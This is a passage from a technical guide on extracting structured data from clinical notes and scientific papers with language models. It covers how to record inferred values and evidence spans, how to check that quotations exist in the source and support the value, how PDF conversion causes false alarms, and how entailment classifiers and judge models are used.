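| **Permitted premises** | Age, sex and creatinine, all stated in the same note | The name of the disease, an abbreviation or a synonym | A temperature given for this measurement, or for all band gap measurements in the paper |
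| **Knowledge source** | 2021 CKD-EPI equation | The project's list of abbreviations and synonyms | None |
| **Exceptions** | Children, patients on dialysis and patients whose creatinine is changing quickly | Family history, suspected diabetes and metformin without a diagnosis | The temperature at which the sample was annealed |
| **If a premise is missing** | Leave the field empty. Do not guess the patient's sex. | Leave the field empty. Do not enter "no diabetes". | Enter "not reported". Do not enter 25 °C. |

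The knowledge source should include a date or version, since the 2009 and 2021 equations for estimating kidney function give different results. "Medical knowledge" is too vague for a reviewer to look up.

A team looking for possible trial participants could use the same template to allow more inferences. For example, it could add metformin as a permitted premise for diabetes, unless the note gives another reason for the prescription. A nurse would then check the resulting list of patients, so the field should be called "possible type 2 diabetes".

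Two specialists can separately apply a rule to a few awkward cases before it is used on thousands of documents. These might include a metformin prescription for prediabetes or a creatinine result from a patient with sudden kidney failure. If the specialists fill in the field differently, the rule needs clearer wording or another exception.

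## Designing the record so that inference is visible

Once a team has decided which inferences to allow, the record has to show where the system made them. In an ordinary table, an eGFR of 57 from the laboratory looks exactly like one that software calculated from the patient's creatinine, so the record needs to store more than the value.

### Six entries for each value

The table shows a layout with six entries, filled in for three fields of the running clinical note.

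| Entry | Creatinine | eGFR | Penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value as written** | 1.4 mg/dL | Empty | Empty |
| **Normalised value** | 124 µmol/L | 57 mL/min per 1.73 m² | Empty |
| **Span** | "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL" (70–90) | "62-year-old man" (0–15), "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL" (70–90) | Empty |
| **Status** | Stated | Inferred | Absent |
| **Premises** | Not needed | Age 62, male, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | Empty |
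| **Rule** | Not needed | 2021 CKD-EPI equation | Empty |

The numbers in brackets are character positions in the note, counted from zero. The second number is the position just after the last quoted character. Software should find these positions by searching the note for the quoted words, because language models are bad at counting characters.

The creatinine value counts as stated because only its unit has changed. With both the original and converted values in the record, a reviewer can check the extraction and the conversion separately.

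The record has no as-written value for the eGFR, so a reviewer can see that the note doesn't report one. The spans support the premises used to calculate it. If the laboratory later corrects the creatinine, software can find and recalculate every value that used it as a premise.

For the allergy, "absent" means only that the note doesn't mention one. If the doctor had written "no known drug allergies", the field would contain a stated "no", with those words as its span. Anyone prescribing penicillin needs to know whether the patient has no allergy or the note just doesn't mention allergies.

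Software can also use these entries to reject any inferred value that lacks a premise or uses a rule the project hasn't approved for that field. For example, a hospital could prohibit inferring diabetes from metformin. But the model assigns the status and may label a remembered value as stated, so software has to check the spans as well.

### Why every field needs an empty option

A language model writes a record piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible continuation at each point. Some systems enforce the record's format by blocking continuations that would violate it. Suppose a model reading the running note gives "not reported" a probability of 90% for penicillin allergy, "no" 7% and "yes" 3%. If the format permits only "yes" and "no", the probability of "no" rises to 70% and that of "yes" to 30%. The system then has to write one of them, although the note supports neither,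 and the answer will look like any other in the table.

A prompt can have the same effect without any blocking. *MatExtractBench* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on papers about perovskite solar cells and nanozymes, which are nanomaterials that speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do. The nanozyme records have a field for each of eleven elements, such as nitrogen and sulfur. In the reference answers, 1 means the paper gives evidence that the material contains the element, 0 means it gives evidence that the material doesn't, and null means the paper doesn't settle the question. If a paper never mentions sulfur, that alone doesn't justify a 0.

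The prompt, however, tells the models to answer 1 or 0 for every element and never null. The scoring then counts any 1 or 0 as a false positive where the reference answer is null, so a model that follows the instructions is marked wrong every time the paper leaves the question open. This could affect the scores a lot, since these elements make up 11 of the 23 fields.

He and colleagues disclose the mismatch, but they report scores only for all fields together, so its effect is unknown. It can't explain most of the errors in the benchmark as a whole. On average, 54% of the values a model filled in for nanozymes were correct, compared with 34% for solar cells, where the prompt allows null in every field.

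The benchmark handles values from outside databases more carefully. Some of its nanozyme data comes from sources such as the Materials Project, a public database of material properties. If the paper doesn't support a value, He and colleagues keep it as auxiliary information and don't count it as a correct extraction, so a model gets no credit for supplying it from memory. A working database could likewise put outside values in separate columns.

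A model may enter a value the text doesn't support even when it can leave the field empty. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) had models fill in eleven fields from 579 German pathology reports on prostate cancer operations, and again from English translations. The models could answer "Not mentioned". GPT-4 and the larger version of Llama 3 were at least 97% accurate overall, but the models often confused two similar codes: pN1, which means that cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, and Pn1, which means that it has grown around nerves. When a report contained Pn1 but no lymph node status, models sometimes entered pN1, which would make the disease look more advanced than the report had established.

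Such an error can also hide a correct value. Many patients had more than one report, and Grothey and colleagues used the newest first, going back to an older one only for fields the newest didn't mention. If a model invented pN1 from the newest report, the system would never check an older report that gave the real status.

Grothey and colleagues also tested the models on ten reports without cancer, for which "Not mentioned" was the right answer in every field. GPT-4 invented no values, the larger Llama 3 model invented them in 2% of its answers, and the smaller one in 6%. The older Llama 2 models invented values much more often. Each model gave only about 110 answers, one for each of eleven fields per report, so 2% is about two answers. The test was also easier than normal use, because a report without cancer is unlikely to contain a code like Pn1 that a model could mistake for the missing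 value.

Further training can make the problem worse by teaching a model which values to expect. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 117 publications on extracting data from clinical studies. In one of them, models trained on randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, supplied typical trial details for papers that didn't report trials. In another, models without this training also made up numbers of participants. The review gives no rates for these errors and covers publications only up to August 2024, so it can't show how often newer models make them.

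A field such as "number of patients assigned to placebo" doesn't apply to a survey, which is different from the value being missing. The system should therefore first identify the type of study, quoting a span of the paper as evidence, and skip the trial fields if the paper isn't a trial.

Annotators writing reference answers need the option to leave a field empty too. Schmidt and colleagues mention a project in which annotators inferred details that papers had left out, which made their labels less consistent. A model trained on those labels could learn to guess in the same way.

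### What LangExtract ties to the source

Existing software offers some of this layout. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) describes an open-source Google library that was first used on medical text. The user writes instructions and a few examples, and a language model returns pieces of text, each with a class, such as "medication", and optional attributes. The library searches the source for each piece and stores its position, so a reviewer can see it highlighted in the original document.

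Attributes don't have to come from the source. In a sample prompt based on *Romeo and Juliet*, the extracted text is "ROMEO" and an attribute gives his emotional state as "wonder", a word that doesn't occur in the quoted lines. Goel and Kiraly present the use of world knowledge as a feature but warn that the accuracy of inferred information depends heavily on the model and the examples in the prompt.

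For the running note, a model could return "Metformin 500 mg BID" with the attribute "indication: type 2 diabetes". The library would highlight the prescription, and a reviewer might take the highlighting as evidence for the diagnosis too.

Google has kept developing the library and released version 1.5.0 in May 2026 (*Langextract v1.5.0*, 2026). *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to a LangExtract edition for the Elixir programming language, follows the matching rules of version 1.6.0. It describes attributes as "untrusted" and gives each piece of extracted text one of four statuses. The examples below apply its rules to the running note.

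| Text from the model | Status | Match in the note |
|---|---|---|
| "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL" | Exact | The whole phrase |
| "Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL" | Lesser | Only the beginning of the phrase |
| "Takes metformin 500 mg BID" | Fuzzy | Similar wording, without "takes" |
| "Allergic to penicillin" | Not found | None |

The wrong creatinine value still gets a position in the note, because a "lesser" match needs only the opening of the phrase to agree. Users can switch off lesser matches, but the software may then accept the same phrase as a fuzzy match, which by default requires only three-quarters of the words or symbols to agree. For measurements, it is safer to accept only exact matches and send everything else to a reviewer.

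Even an exact match ignores capitalization, so if a model returned "pN1" for a pathology report that contained only "Pn1", these rules would give it the best status. The search also doesn't test whether the model chose the right class. It would find "152/94" in the running note even if the model had labelled it a laboratory result.

An exact match grounds the extracted text, apart from its capitalisation, but not the class or the attributes. In the six-entry layout, the extracted text belongs under "value as written". An attribute can supply a normalised or inferred value, but that value needs its own status and, if inferred, its own premises and rule.

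Positions also depend on whether the software counts characters, as Google's library does, or bytes, as the Elixir edition does. The symbol "°" is one character but takes up two bytes in the usual encoding. In the running materials sentence, the two counts would disagree from the first "°C" onwards, so software that mixed them up would highlight the wrong text.

### Requiring a quotation and a subject

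Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *TASCopilot*, report the effect of making their own records stricter. TASCopilot helps scientists plan and analyse neutron-scattering experiments, which probe the structure and magnetism of materials. It also extracts facts from published papers. With the original prompt, a model extracted 492 facts from 33 papers, and two coauthors of *TASCopilot* reviewed 334 of them.

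The model marked 268 of the reviewed facts as supported. The reviewers judged 186 of those (69%) to be correct with a sound citation. Another 27 had the right value but a faulty quotation, such as one assembled from separate fragments. The other 55 were too vague, in the wrong field or unsupported by the quotation. Asking the same model whether each passage supported its value did not reliably find the mistakes. The model flagged 32 of 69 wrong values and 30 of 224 correct facts.

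Jacobson and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to require a short, exact quotation for every fact. A fact without one gets the status "ambiguous" instead of "supported". Each fact also has a separate entry for its subject, meaning the material or other thing that the value describes. If a paper mentions three instruments, the model has to record three facts.

With the new prompt, the same model extracted 868 facts from the same papers and marked 841 as supported. One coauthor reviewed 59 of these and judged 56 (95%) to be correct with a sound citation.

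The improvement from 69% to 95% probably exaggerates the effect of the new prompt. The first review started with facts that software had flagged for doubtful citations, whereas the second used a random sample. Jacobson and colleagues warn that the two percentages aren't directly comparable. They also developed and tested the prompt on the same 33 papers, so it may do worse on other papers. The 95% is based on only 59 facts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to 98%.

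Counting the quotations that software could find in the papers gives a fairer comparison, because the count doesn't depend on the reviewers. Software found 503 of 545 quotations (92%) before the prompt changed and 852 of 860 (99%) afterward. The new prompt clearly led to better quotations, but several instructions changed at once, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

Quotations didn't prevent every error. In two of the 59 facts, the model put real information in the wrong field. It stored an abbreviation as a chemical composition and the strain applied to a sample as the sample's form.

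Recording the subject separately helps reviewers catch misattribution. In the running materials example, a reviewer who sees "3.25 eV" next to "films annealed at 800 °C" can check both against the text and see that they don't belong together. But the subject may be some distance from the value, even in a different chunk, since software often splits long documents. Google addressed this in version 1.2.0 of LangExtract, which can link "She" in one chunk to "Dr. Sarah Johnson" in another. When the subject comes from elsewhere in the document, the record needs a separate span for it.

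When a record marks a fact as absent, it should also state which parts of the document the system searched. TASCopilot's reviewers confirmed 18 of the model's 19 reports that a fact was not found. But the model had seen only each paper's title, abstract and figure captions and one 3,000-character passage about the experiment, so the facts could still have been elsewhere in the paper.

### Normalising during extraction or afterwards

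A model can normalise a value while extracting it, or it can copy the value first and leave the rewriting to a second step. MatExtractBench uses the one-step approach for solar cells and requires voltages in volts, given as the number alone. If a paper reports 1,120 mV, the model should return 1.12. If it returns 1.21, the output doesn't show whether the model misread the paper or converted the value incorrectly. The benchmark standardises units and number formats before scoring, but that can't recover the original wording.

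Copying first preserves the wording but can lose the context, as when a second model assigned the alloy strength to the wrong test. Schmidt and colleagues describe a simpler example, in which a trial reports doses of "10 or 20 mg". If the first step copies only "10", the second step has no unit to work with. Similarly, when a paper gives the number of patients in each group but no total, a system that adds up the wrong figures can inflate the total, particularly if some patients have dropped out.

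A single field for both versions can also make a good answer look wrong. Some models in Grothey and colleagues' study answered "pN0 (0/4)" where the expected answer was "pN0". The "(0/4)" means that none of the four lymph nodes examined contained cancer, so the answer was medically right but broke the format. With separate fields, the longer version could go under "value as written" and the shorter one under "normalised value".

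Scoring the entries separately also makes comparisons fairer. Schmidt and colleagues note that systems tend to score lower when they must map text to standard concepts than when they only need to find the relevant words. A single score doesn't distinguish errors in finding the words from errors in mapping them.

For most fields, the best compromise is for the model to return the value as written, the unit and any ontology code together, while it still has the context. If a paper gives doses of "10 or 20 mg", for example, the record for the lower dose would have the whole phrase as its span and 10 mg as its normalised value. Ordinary software can then convert the units. If the model has also supplied a converted number, the software can compare the two results and send any disagreement to a reviewer.

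## Checking that the quoted passage exists and contains the value

If every value comes with a quotation, software can search the source document for the quotation and then look for the value inside it. This requires no language model and very little computation. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the passages behind 28,914 extracted facts in minutes of ordinary processor time.

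The hard part is deciding how closely the quotation must match the source. A strict search rejects many real quotations because of a line break or a dash, while a lenient one accepts quotations in which the model has changed the number.

### Preparing the text

Before searching for the quotation, software makes simplified copies of both the quotation and the document. It might convert everything to lower case, replace all kinds of dash with a single one, and rejoin words split by a line break.

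In *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 18,580 quotations from 1,020 chemistry papers and tried to find each one in its paper's PDF. An ordinary text search found 43.6%. Their method, which simplifies the text and then allows approximate matches, found about 92%, and reviewers from their laboratory judged nearly all of those locations to be exactly right. The ordinary search therefore missed almost half of the quotations even though they were in the papers, and a system that treated every failed search as a hallucination would have rejected them. Simplifying the text accounted for more of the gain than approximate matching did.

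But simplification can also erase differences that matter. In lower case, mW (milliwatts) and MW (megawatts) look the same, although they differ by a factor of a billion. A standard way of replacing special characters with plain ones turns 10⁵ into 105. Replacing hyphens with spaces turns −7.1 eV into 7.1 eV if the paper uses a hyphen as a minus sign.

For this reason, software should change only the copies. Liu and colleagues store the original position of every character in the simplified text, so after finding a match, software can go back to the original wording and compare the numbers and units there.

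*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes building a database of electro-optic crystals, which bend light differently under a voltage. A step in the early software that was supposed to repair the spacing in the text of papers instead broke the formula BaTiO3 into "Ba Ti O", and every later step worked with the damaged text.

### Searching for the quotation

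The strictest search accepts a quotation only if all of it appears in the document as one continuous passage. It rejects a quotation with even one added, missing or changed word.

A partial search requires only that a long enough piece of the quotation appear in the source. The rule in Sharma (2026), *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, accepts either the whole quotation or any six consecutive words from it, so a quotation of fewer than six words must match in full. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, look for at least four consecutive words or symbols in clinical notes. They treat evidence of five or fewer characters as unusable, which makes sense because a word as short as "pain" could come from almost anywhere in a note.

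A fuzzy search scores the overall similarity and accepts anything above a threshold. Liu and colleagues use one when the exact search fails. It compares the quotation with passages of roughly the same length and counts the words that both contain in the same order:

> score = shared words in order ÷ number of words in the longer text

The quotation must have at least five words and a score of at least 0.8. LangExtract's Elixir edition also requires the matching words to be close together, so that words scattered across a page don't count as a match.

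The table shows how three of these rules apply to the running materials sentence: "TiO2 films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase, with a band gap of 3.25 eV, while films annealed at 800 °C were rutile." Each number or unit counts as one word.

| Quotation from the model | Exact search | Six consecutive words | Fuzzy search at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
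| "Films heated at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were rutile" | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| "A band gap of 3.0 eV" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| "Films annealed at 800 °C had a band gap of 3.25 eV" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "The annealing took place in argon" | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the exact search rejects the quotation that changes "annealed" to "heated", although the change is harmless. Both lenient searches accept the change from "anatase" to "rutile", which makes the sentence false. In "A band gap of 3.0 eV", the only wrong word is the number to be extracted. The quotation about the 800 °C films gives them the other films' band gap, and it passes the six-word rule because "a band gap of 3.25 eV" is six words long.

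Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong digit can change less of the text than a harmless interruption such as a citation. The basic score in RapidFuzz, a text-comparison library, is twice the number of characters that two texts share in order, divided by their combined length. The phrases "with a band gap of 3.25 eV" and "with a band gap of 3.05 eV" share 25 of their 26 characters and score 96%. If the paper says "with a band gap [12,13] of 3.25 eV", the correct quotation without the citation scores only 87%.

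Another RapidFuzz score gives 100% whenever one text contains all the words of the other, so "penicillin allergy" scores 100% against "no penicillin allergy".

Thresholds also vary between systems. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether research papers contain new ideas, accepts quotations that score above 0.6. If the quotation and the passage each have ten words, up to three words can differ, while a threshold of 0.8 allows two. In either case, one of the changed words could be the value.

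It is safer to use the fuzzy search only to find the passage. Software can then compare every number, unit, name and negation in the quotation with the original text and reject the quotation if any differ. If they all match, the record should store the document's wording instead of the model's.

Some systems avoid having the model retype quotations. In *SafeLLM* (2026), which retrieves information from clinical guidelines, a model can return line numbers instead of text. If software then copies those lines, the quotation can't contain an invented word, though the model may still choose the wrong lines. Line numbers worked best for documents that resemble protocols. For long documents, having the model draft an answer first worked better.

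### Looking for the value

A real quotation may not contain the value it is supposed to support. Software should look in the quotation for the value as written, including its unit, and match complete numbers only. Otherwise, a search for "2" will match "TiO2" and a search for "3.2" will match "3.25".

The software also has to find where the quotation ends, because PDF files store text in pieces that can run on into the next sentence. Liu and colleagues found that highlighting whole pieces instead of the exact quotation added an average of 63 characters, which is enough to include another measurement.

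Finding a value somewhere in the document is much weaker evidence than finding it in the quotation. For example, there are 900 possible values from 1.00 to 9.99. If a paper contains 90 of them, a value chosen at random has a 10% chance of appearing there, compared with about 0.3% for a quotation that contains three. Models tend to invent plausible values, so the real chances of a coincidental match are higher in both cases.

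A calculated value, such as the eGFR of 57 from the running clinical note, may not appear in the text. Software then has to look for the premises and repeat the calculation.

### The density functional theory audit

Sharma used both kinds of check in an audit of physics papers that use density functional theory, a method for calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics. Other researchers can't repeat a calculation without knowing its settings, so Sharma wanted to find out how often papers report them. In August 2026, Sharma's software had collected the 57 papers in the audit, all on very thin materials whose atoms form pentagons.

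Sharma used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. For each of 20 settings, the model had to indicate whether the paper reported the setting, give its value and quote a supporting sentence. Sharma ran the model three times on each paper and combined the answers that passed the quotation check.

Before the check removed anything, software could find 93.3% of the quotations. Of the 475 answers in the final data, 473 had a matching quotation and two had no quotation. Software needs a separate rule to reject empty quotations, because searching for empty text always succeeds in many programming languages.

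Sharma tested the values in two ways. One test checked whether the model's value followed from the numbers in the quotation, after converting their units if necessary. It did for 95.3% of 169 numbers. The test recorded its results but didn't change the data.

The other test required the model's number to appear verbatim somewhere in the document. If it didn't, software deleted the number but kept the answer that the paper reported the setting. The software deleted 51 numbers, or 16.4% of those it could test. That implies it could test about 311, so the two tests covered different sets and their results don't combine into a single error rate.

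An expert also made 201 judgements about which settings 25 of the papers reported. When the system marked a setting as reported, it was right 95.7% of the time, but it found only 67.3% of the reported settings. A quotation check can't recover the missed settings because it can only reject answers the system has already given. The system found every required setting in only 19 of the 57 papers, but it may have missed settings in some of the others.

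The 95.7% also doesn't measure whether the values were right. The expert labelled the name of the software package in ten cases, and the system got eight right. In the other two, it correctly detected that the paper named a package but recorded the wrong name.

### Errors that leave no warning

Sharma describes several errors that produce a normal-looking record. In one, the model gives another material's constant from memory. Penta-graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms arranged in pentagons, has a lattice constant (the distance over which its pattern repeats) of 3.64 Å. The model fabricated data for papers about other materials by entering this figure. It also invented smooth series of numbers, such as binding energies that ran in even steps from −7.1 to −7.7 eV.

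The model can also enter a placeholder such as 0.0 or 1.0 because the format requires a number and the paper doesn't give one. Searching the whole document for the value may not catch this, since many papers contain "1.0" somewhere, so the format still needs to allow an empty field.

The model also supplied quotations that contradicted its answers. In 30 cases, or 5.7%, it marked a setting as reported but gave as evidence a sentence stating that the authors had not reported it. If the model made up that sentence, a search of the document will usually fail to find it. But a real quotation can also contradict the answer. For example, "denies chest pain" appears in many clinical notes, and it would pass the search if a model cited it as evidence of chest pain.

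Two other failures left information out. The software that ran the model silently cut off the beginning of the input for 9 of 69 papers. On the laptop, the model returned nothing for 21 of the 69 papers in at least one of the three runs, and for 17 in every run. An empty record contains no quotations to check, so it looks the same as a record of a paper that reports nothing.

Sharma credits the verbatim test with catching the memorised constants, but the test can't show how many of the 51 deleted values came from memory. Placeholders and values that the model converted correctly may also be missing from the text.

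### A correct value rejected and a wrong one accepted

Suppose a paper gives an energy setting as 40 Ry (rydbergs), but the record requires electronvolts. One rydberg is 13.606 eV, so the correct value is about 544 eV. A verbatim test would delete this value because the number 544 doesn't appear in the paper.

If the model changes the unit but not the number, it will enter 40 eV. That is too low by a factor of almost 14, but a test that checks only for the number will accept it because the paper contains "40". Manoj and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their first system, which changed unit labels without converting the numbers.

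Software can prevent both errors by doing the conversion itself. Let x be the number in the quotation, c the conversion factor and v the value in the record. The software accepts v if

> |v − cx| ÷ |cx| ≤ t

where t is a small tolerance for rounding. Here cx is 544.24 eV. A value of 544 eV differs from it by 0.04%, while 40 eV differs by 93%, so a tolerance of 0.5% accepts the first and rejects the second. A tolerance of 5% would be too generous, because it would accept anything from about 517 to 571 eV.

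Sharma's unit-aware test made such conversions, but the test that deleted values looked for the exact number, so some of the 51 deleted values may have been correct.

When a record stores the original and normalised values separately, such as 40 Ry and 544 eV, the quotation must contain 40 Ry, and converting it must give 544 eV. Manoj and colleagues similarly compare the stored text, the number read from it and the converted number. In some of their records, the number and the wording it came from disagreed a hundredfold.

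The opposite error is to accept a number the model remembered because it appears in the paper for another reason. Suppose a paper about a new material gives penta-graphene's lattice constant of 3.64 Å in its introduction, for comparison. The model misses the new material's lattice constant and enters 3.64 Å from memory. A search of the whole document finds that number in the introduction, so the wrong value passes the check.

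A search limited to the quotation would reject the value if the model had quoted a sentence about the new material, but both the quotation and the value would pass if it had quoted the sentence from the introduction. Such comparisons are common in scientific papers, and Manoj and colleagues list them as a frequent source of error.

The matching number may not be a measurement. For one paper, the system reported an electro-optic coefficient of 110 pm/V for cadmium telluride. The "110" came from ⟨110⟩, the name of a direction in the crystal. Searching for the number together with its unit would have avoided this mistake.

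### Tables and figures in climate papers

Acharya and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from 2,000 climate papers, such as which ocean component a climate model contains. Gemini read each PDF directly and returned a supporting passage for every fact. Another program, olmOCR, converted the PDFs to text, and RapidFuzz compared Gemini's passages with that text.

| Similarity required | Unmatched passages, all | Unmatched passages, without tables and figures |
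|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

The paper calls these percentages hallucination rates, but much of the mismatch came from how the two programs turned tables and figures into text. One program might write a table row as "450 °C, anatase, 3.25", while the other might repeat the column headings and write "annealing temperature 450 °C, phase anatase, band gap 3.25 eV". The similarity between the two versions could fall below the threshold even though both are accurate.

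The lower rates show that text comparison was a poor way to check the facts from tables and figures, but not that those facts were correct. This seriously limits its use for checking data extracted from materials and clinical papers, which often put their main results in tables.

The instructions to Gemini also caused mismatches. They required it to replace expressions such as "this model" with the full name, so an answer that followed them would differ from the paper's wording. A separate entry for the subject makes this rewriting unnecessary.

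In the full system, the passage check removed 1,014 facts, and a judge model considered about 835 of them correct. But the judge saw only the fact and the passage, not the paper. If Gemini had invented both a fact and a passage that supported it, the judge could have marked the fact as correct. The check may therefore have been right to reject some of those 835 facts.

The same problem affects the comparison of the system with and without the check. The judge approved 98.96% of the final facts in both cases, but this score can't measure the check's main benefit, because the score is based on the assumption that the passage is real.

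One of the rejected facts was that the Integrated Forecasting System, a weather model, has 137 vertical levels. The number is plausible, and the wording resembled the paper's, but the software couldn't find the quoted passage. Gemini may have put the passage together from a table or caption, or may have already known the figure, and we can't tell which from the failed search alone.

### How PDF conversion creates apparent hallucinations

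A PDF stores the position of each character on the page, but often not which characters belong to the same sentence or table row, so conversion software has to work that out. For scanned pages, it also has to recognise the characters from an image. Manoj and colleagues list several common conversion mistakes, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Mistake | On the page | In the converted text |
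|---|---|---|
| Losing a decimal point | 3.25 eV | 325 eV |
| Losing a minus sign | −7.1 eV | 7.1 eV |
| Flattening a superscript | 10⁵ | 105 |
| Confusing similar digits | 3.25 eV | 8.25 eV |

Software may also read straight across a two-column page. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes how this merges lines from neighbouring columns. A quotation that runs over several lines will then have unrelated text in the middle.

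Smaller errors can also cause an exact search to fail. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) compares several conversion programs on scientific PDFs. GROBID, which works from the characters stored in the file, still made spacing errors around formulas, units and symbols, and mistakes with words split by hyphens. Programs that read an image of the page were better at separating words in chemical text.

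The effect of a conversion error depends on whether the model and the check use the same text. In the climate study, Gemini read the PDF and the check used separately converted text, so a conversion error could make a real quotation look invented. In Sharma's audit, both used the same converted text. This avoids many false alarms, but if conversion turns 3.25 eV into 325 eV, the model can copy the wrong number, which will pass the check because it appears in the converted text.

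Conversion can also remove information completely. Sharma's expert worked from the original PDFs for some of the papers and found six settings, or 6.7%, that conversion had destroyed. The model could not have extracted them from the text it received.

If a search fails, software should therefore convert the PDF with a second program and search again before anyone calls the quotation a hallucination. If neither version contains the quotation, a person can look at the page itself. For a value from a table, the record should include the row and column headings so that the reviewer can find the right cell.

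### A real quotation in the wrong place

Even when the quotation and value both match, the value may be in the wrong field. In some density functional theory programs, "40 Ry" describes how much detail the program uses to represent the electrons' wave functions, while in others it describes the fineness of a grid in space. The sentence containing the number may not show which is meant, so the model has to find the program's name elsewhere in the paper.

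Hooman and colleagues found few invented quotations when they extracted symptoms from clinical notes. Their system flagged 367 of 4,033 answers for correction. For eight of these, the software couldn't find the evidence in the note, and for another 46 it found only a weak match. By contrast, 222 failed a judge model's test of whether the evidence supported the answer. In one case, the model had accurately quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding as evidence of abdominal pain.

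Manoj and colleagues had similar trouble with their crystal database. In an early test, nearly half of the wrong entries had the right number but the wrong label or measurement condition. A later version checked values more strictly, but 30 of the 112 it accepted from three papers were still defective. Simple checks based mainly on crystal symmetry, which determines the coefficients a crystal can have, caught 21 of them. These checks used domain knowledge to find errors without adding any values to the record.

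Such rules miss some mistakes. One paper in Sharma's audit described pentagonal materials with the formula MS2, where M is silicon, germanium or lead. The system stored only M as the material, so it assigned the lattice constant of silicon disulfide, SiS2, to elemental silicon. The evidence passed the quotation check, and running the model again wouldn't have exposed the error, because a real quotation passes every time. Even a search for the material's name could have succeeded, since the paper lists "Si" as an option for M. Sharma found the mistake only by checking the record by hand.

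## Checking that the passage supports the value

A text search could not have caught the silicon disulfide error, because the quotation was real. To find such errors, a system has to check whether the passage's meaning supports the record. Most systems use a trained classifier or a second language model for this.

Both need a complete sentence to test, such as "The TiO2 films annealed at 450 °C had a measured band gap of 3.25 eV". Software can build that sentence from the record's entries for subject, field, value and unit.

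### Seven ways a real passage can fail

Such a sentence makes several assertions, and one can be wrong while the others are right. The first three rows below use the running examples, and the rest use invented passages.

| Part that fails | Passage | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "with a band gap of 3.25 eV, while films annealed at 800 °C were rutile" | The 800 °C films had a band gap of 3.25 eV. |
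| Property | "films annealed at 450 °C" | The researchers deposited the films at 450 °C. |
| Number and unit | "Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL" | His creatinine was 1.4 µmol/L. |
| Experimental condition | "At 10 K, the band gap was 3.31 eV." | At room temperature, the band gap was 3.31 eV. |
| Date | "Creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL in March and is 1.4 mg/dL today." | His creatinine in March was 1.4 mg/dL. |
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumonia." | The patient has pneumonia. |
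| Degree of certainty | "Possible pneumonia in the left lung." | The patient has pneumonia. |

In every row, the number or diagnosis in the claim occurs in the passage, so a search would find it. Ordinary software can catch a wrong unit. It can also look for words such as "no", "denies" and "possible", but it may not be able to tell what they apply to. In "no fever, possible pneumonia", for example, the "no" applies only to the fever. Checking the subject, property or condition usually means interpreting the whole sentence.

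### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage makes the claim true. It works in four steps:

1. Software joins the passage and the claim into one sequence, with a marker between them.
2. The model turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the other words in both texts.
3. A final layer gives a score to each possible answer, usually "supported", "contradicted" and "neither".
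4. Software converts the scores into probabilities and compares them with a threshold.

The usual conversion is:

> probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all answers

If the scores are 2 for "supported", 1 for "neither" and 0 for "contradicted", the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A system that required 90% would send this claim to a reviewer.

A classifier trained on labelled examples to score answers can fail on text that doesn't resemble them. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a DeBERTa-v3 classifier on general question answering, dialogue and summaries. ChatGPT had written the hallucinated examples. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.915 on new examples of the same kind.

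The classifier did little better than guessing on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinated.

PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, scored 80.8% after further training on 484 SciFact examples, compared with 58.2% for DeBERTa-v3 trained only on the same examples. This suggests that a classifier for clinical or materials text should start from a model already trained on text from that field. But the test had only 106 claims, and the evidence either supported or contradicted each one. The result therefore doesn't show whether PubMedBERT can detect an imported fact, which the evidence would neither support nor contradict.

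A classifier also needs enough of the document. A note might give creatinine as 1.4 mg/dL and later correct it to 1.1, and a classifier that sees only the first sentence will approve 1.4.

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of context on a classifier. Its benchmark covers seven subjects, including biomedicine, and annotators marked which source sentences support or contradict each sentence of an answer. One version of the classifier received a single pair of sentences at a time, while the other received the whole answer and all the source text.

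Context raised the F1 for contradicting sentences much more (from 70% to 89%) than for supporting sentences (from 72% to 76%). Annotators had written most of the contradictions for the benchmark, but the test also included 24 that occurred naturally. The version with context found 18 of those 24, and the version without it found one.

Human reviewers need to see contradicting passages too. In an experiment with 30 people, Chu and colleagues highlighted evidence in the source and asked whether each sentence of an answer was fit to use. When the source also contained contradicting evidence, people made the right decision 23% of the time if only the supporting passages were highlighted, and 52% of the time if the contradicting passages were highlighted as well.

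### Judge models

Software sends a judge model the passage, the claim, written instructions and a list of permitted answers, then keeps or rejects the value based on the verdict. A judge is easy to set up because it doesn't need training on labelled pairs, but its verdicts depend heavily on the instructions.

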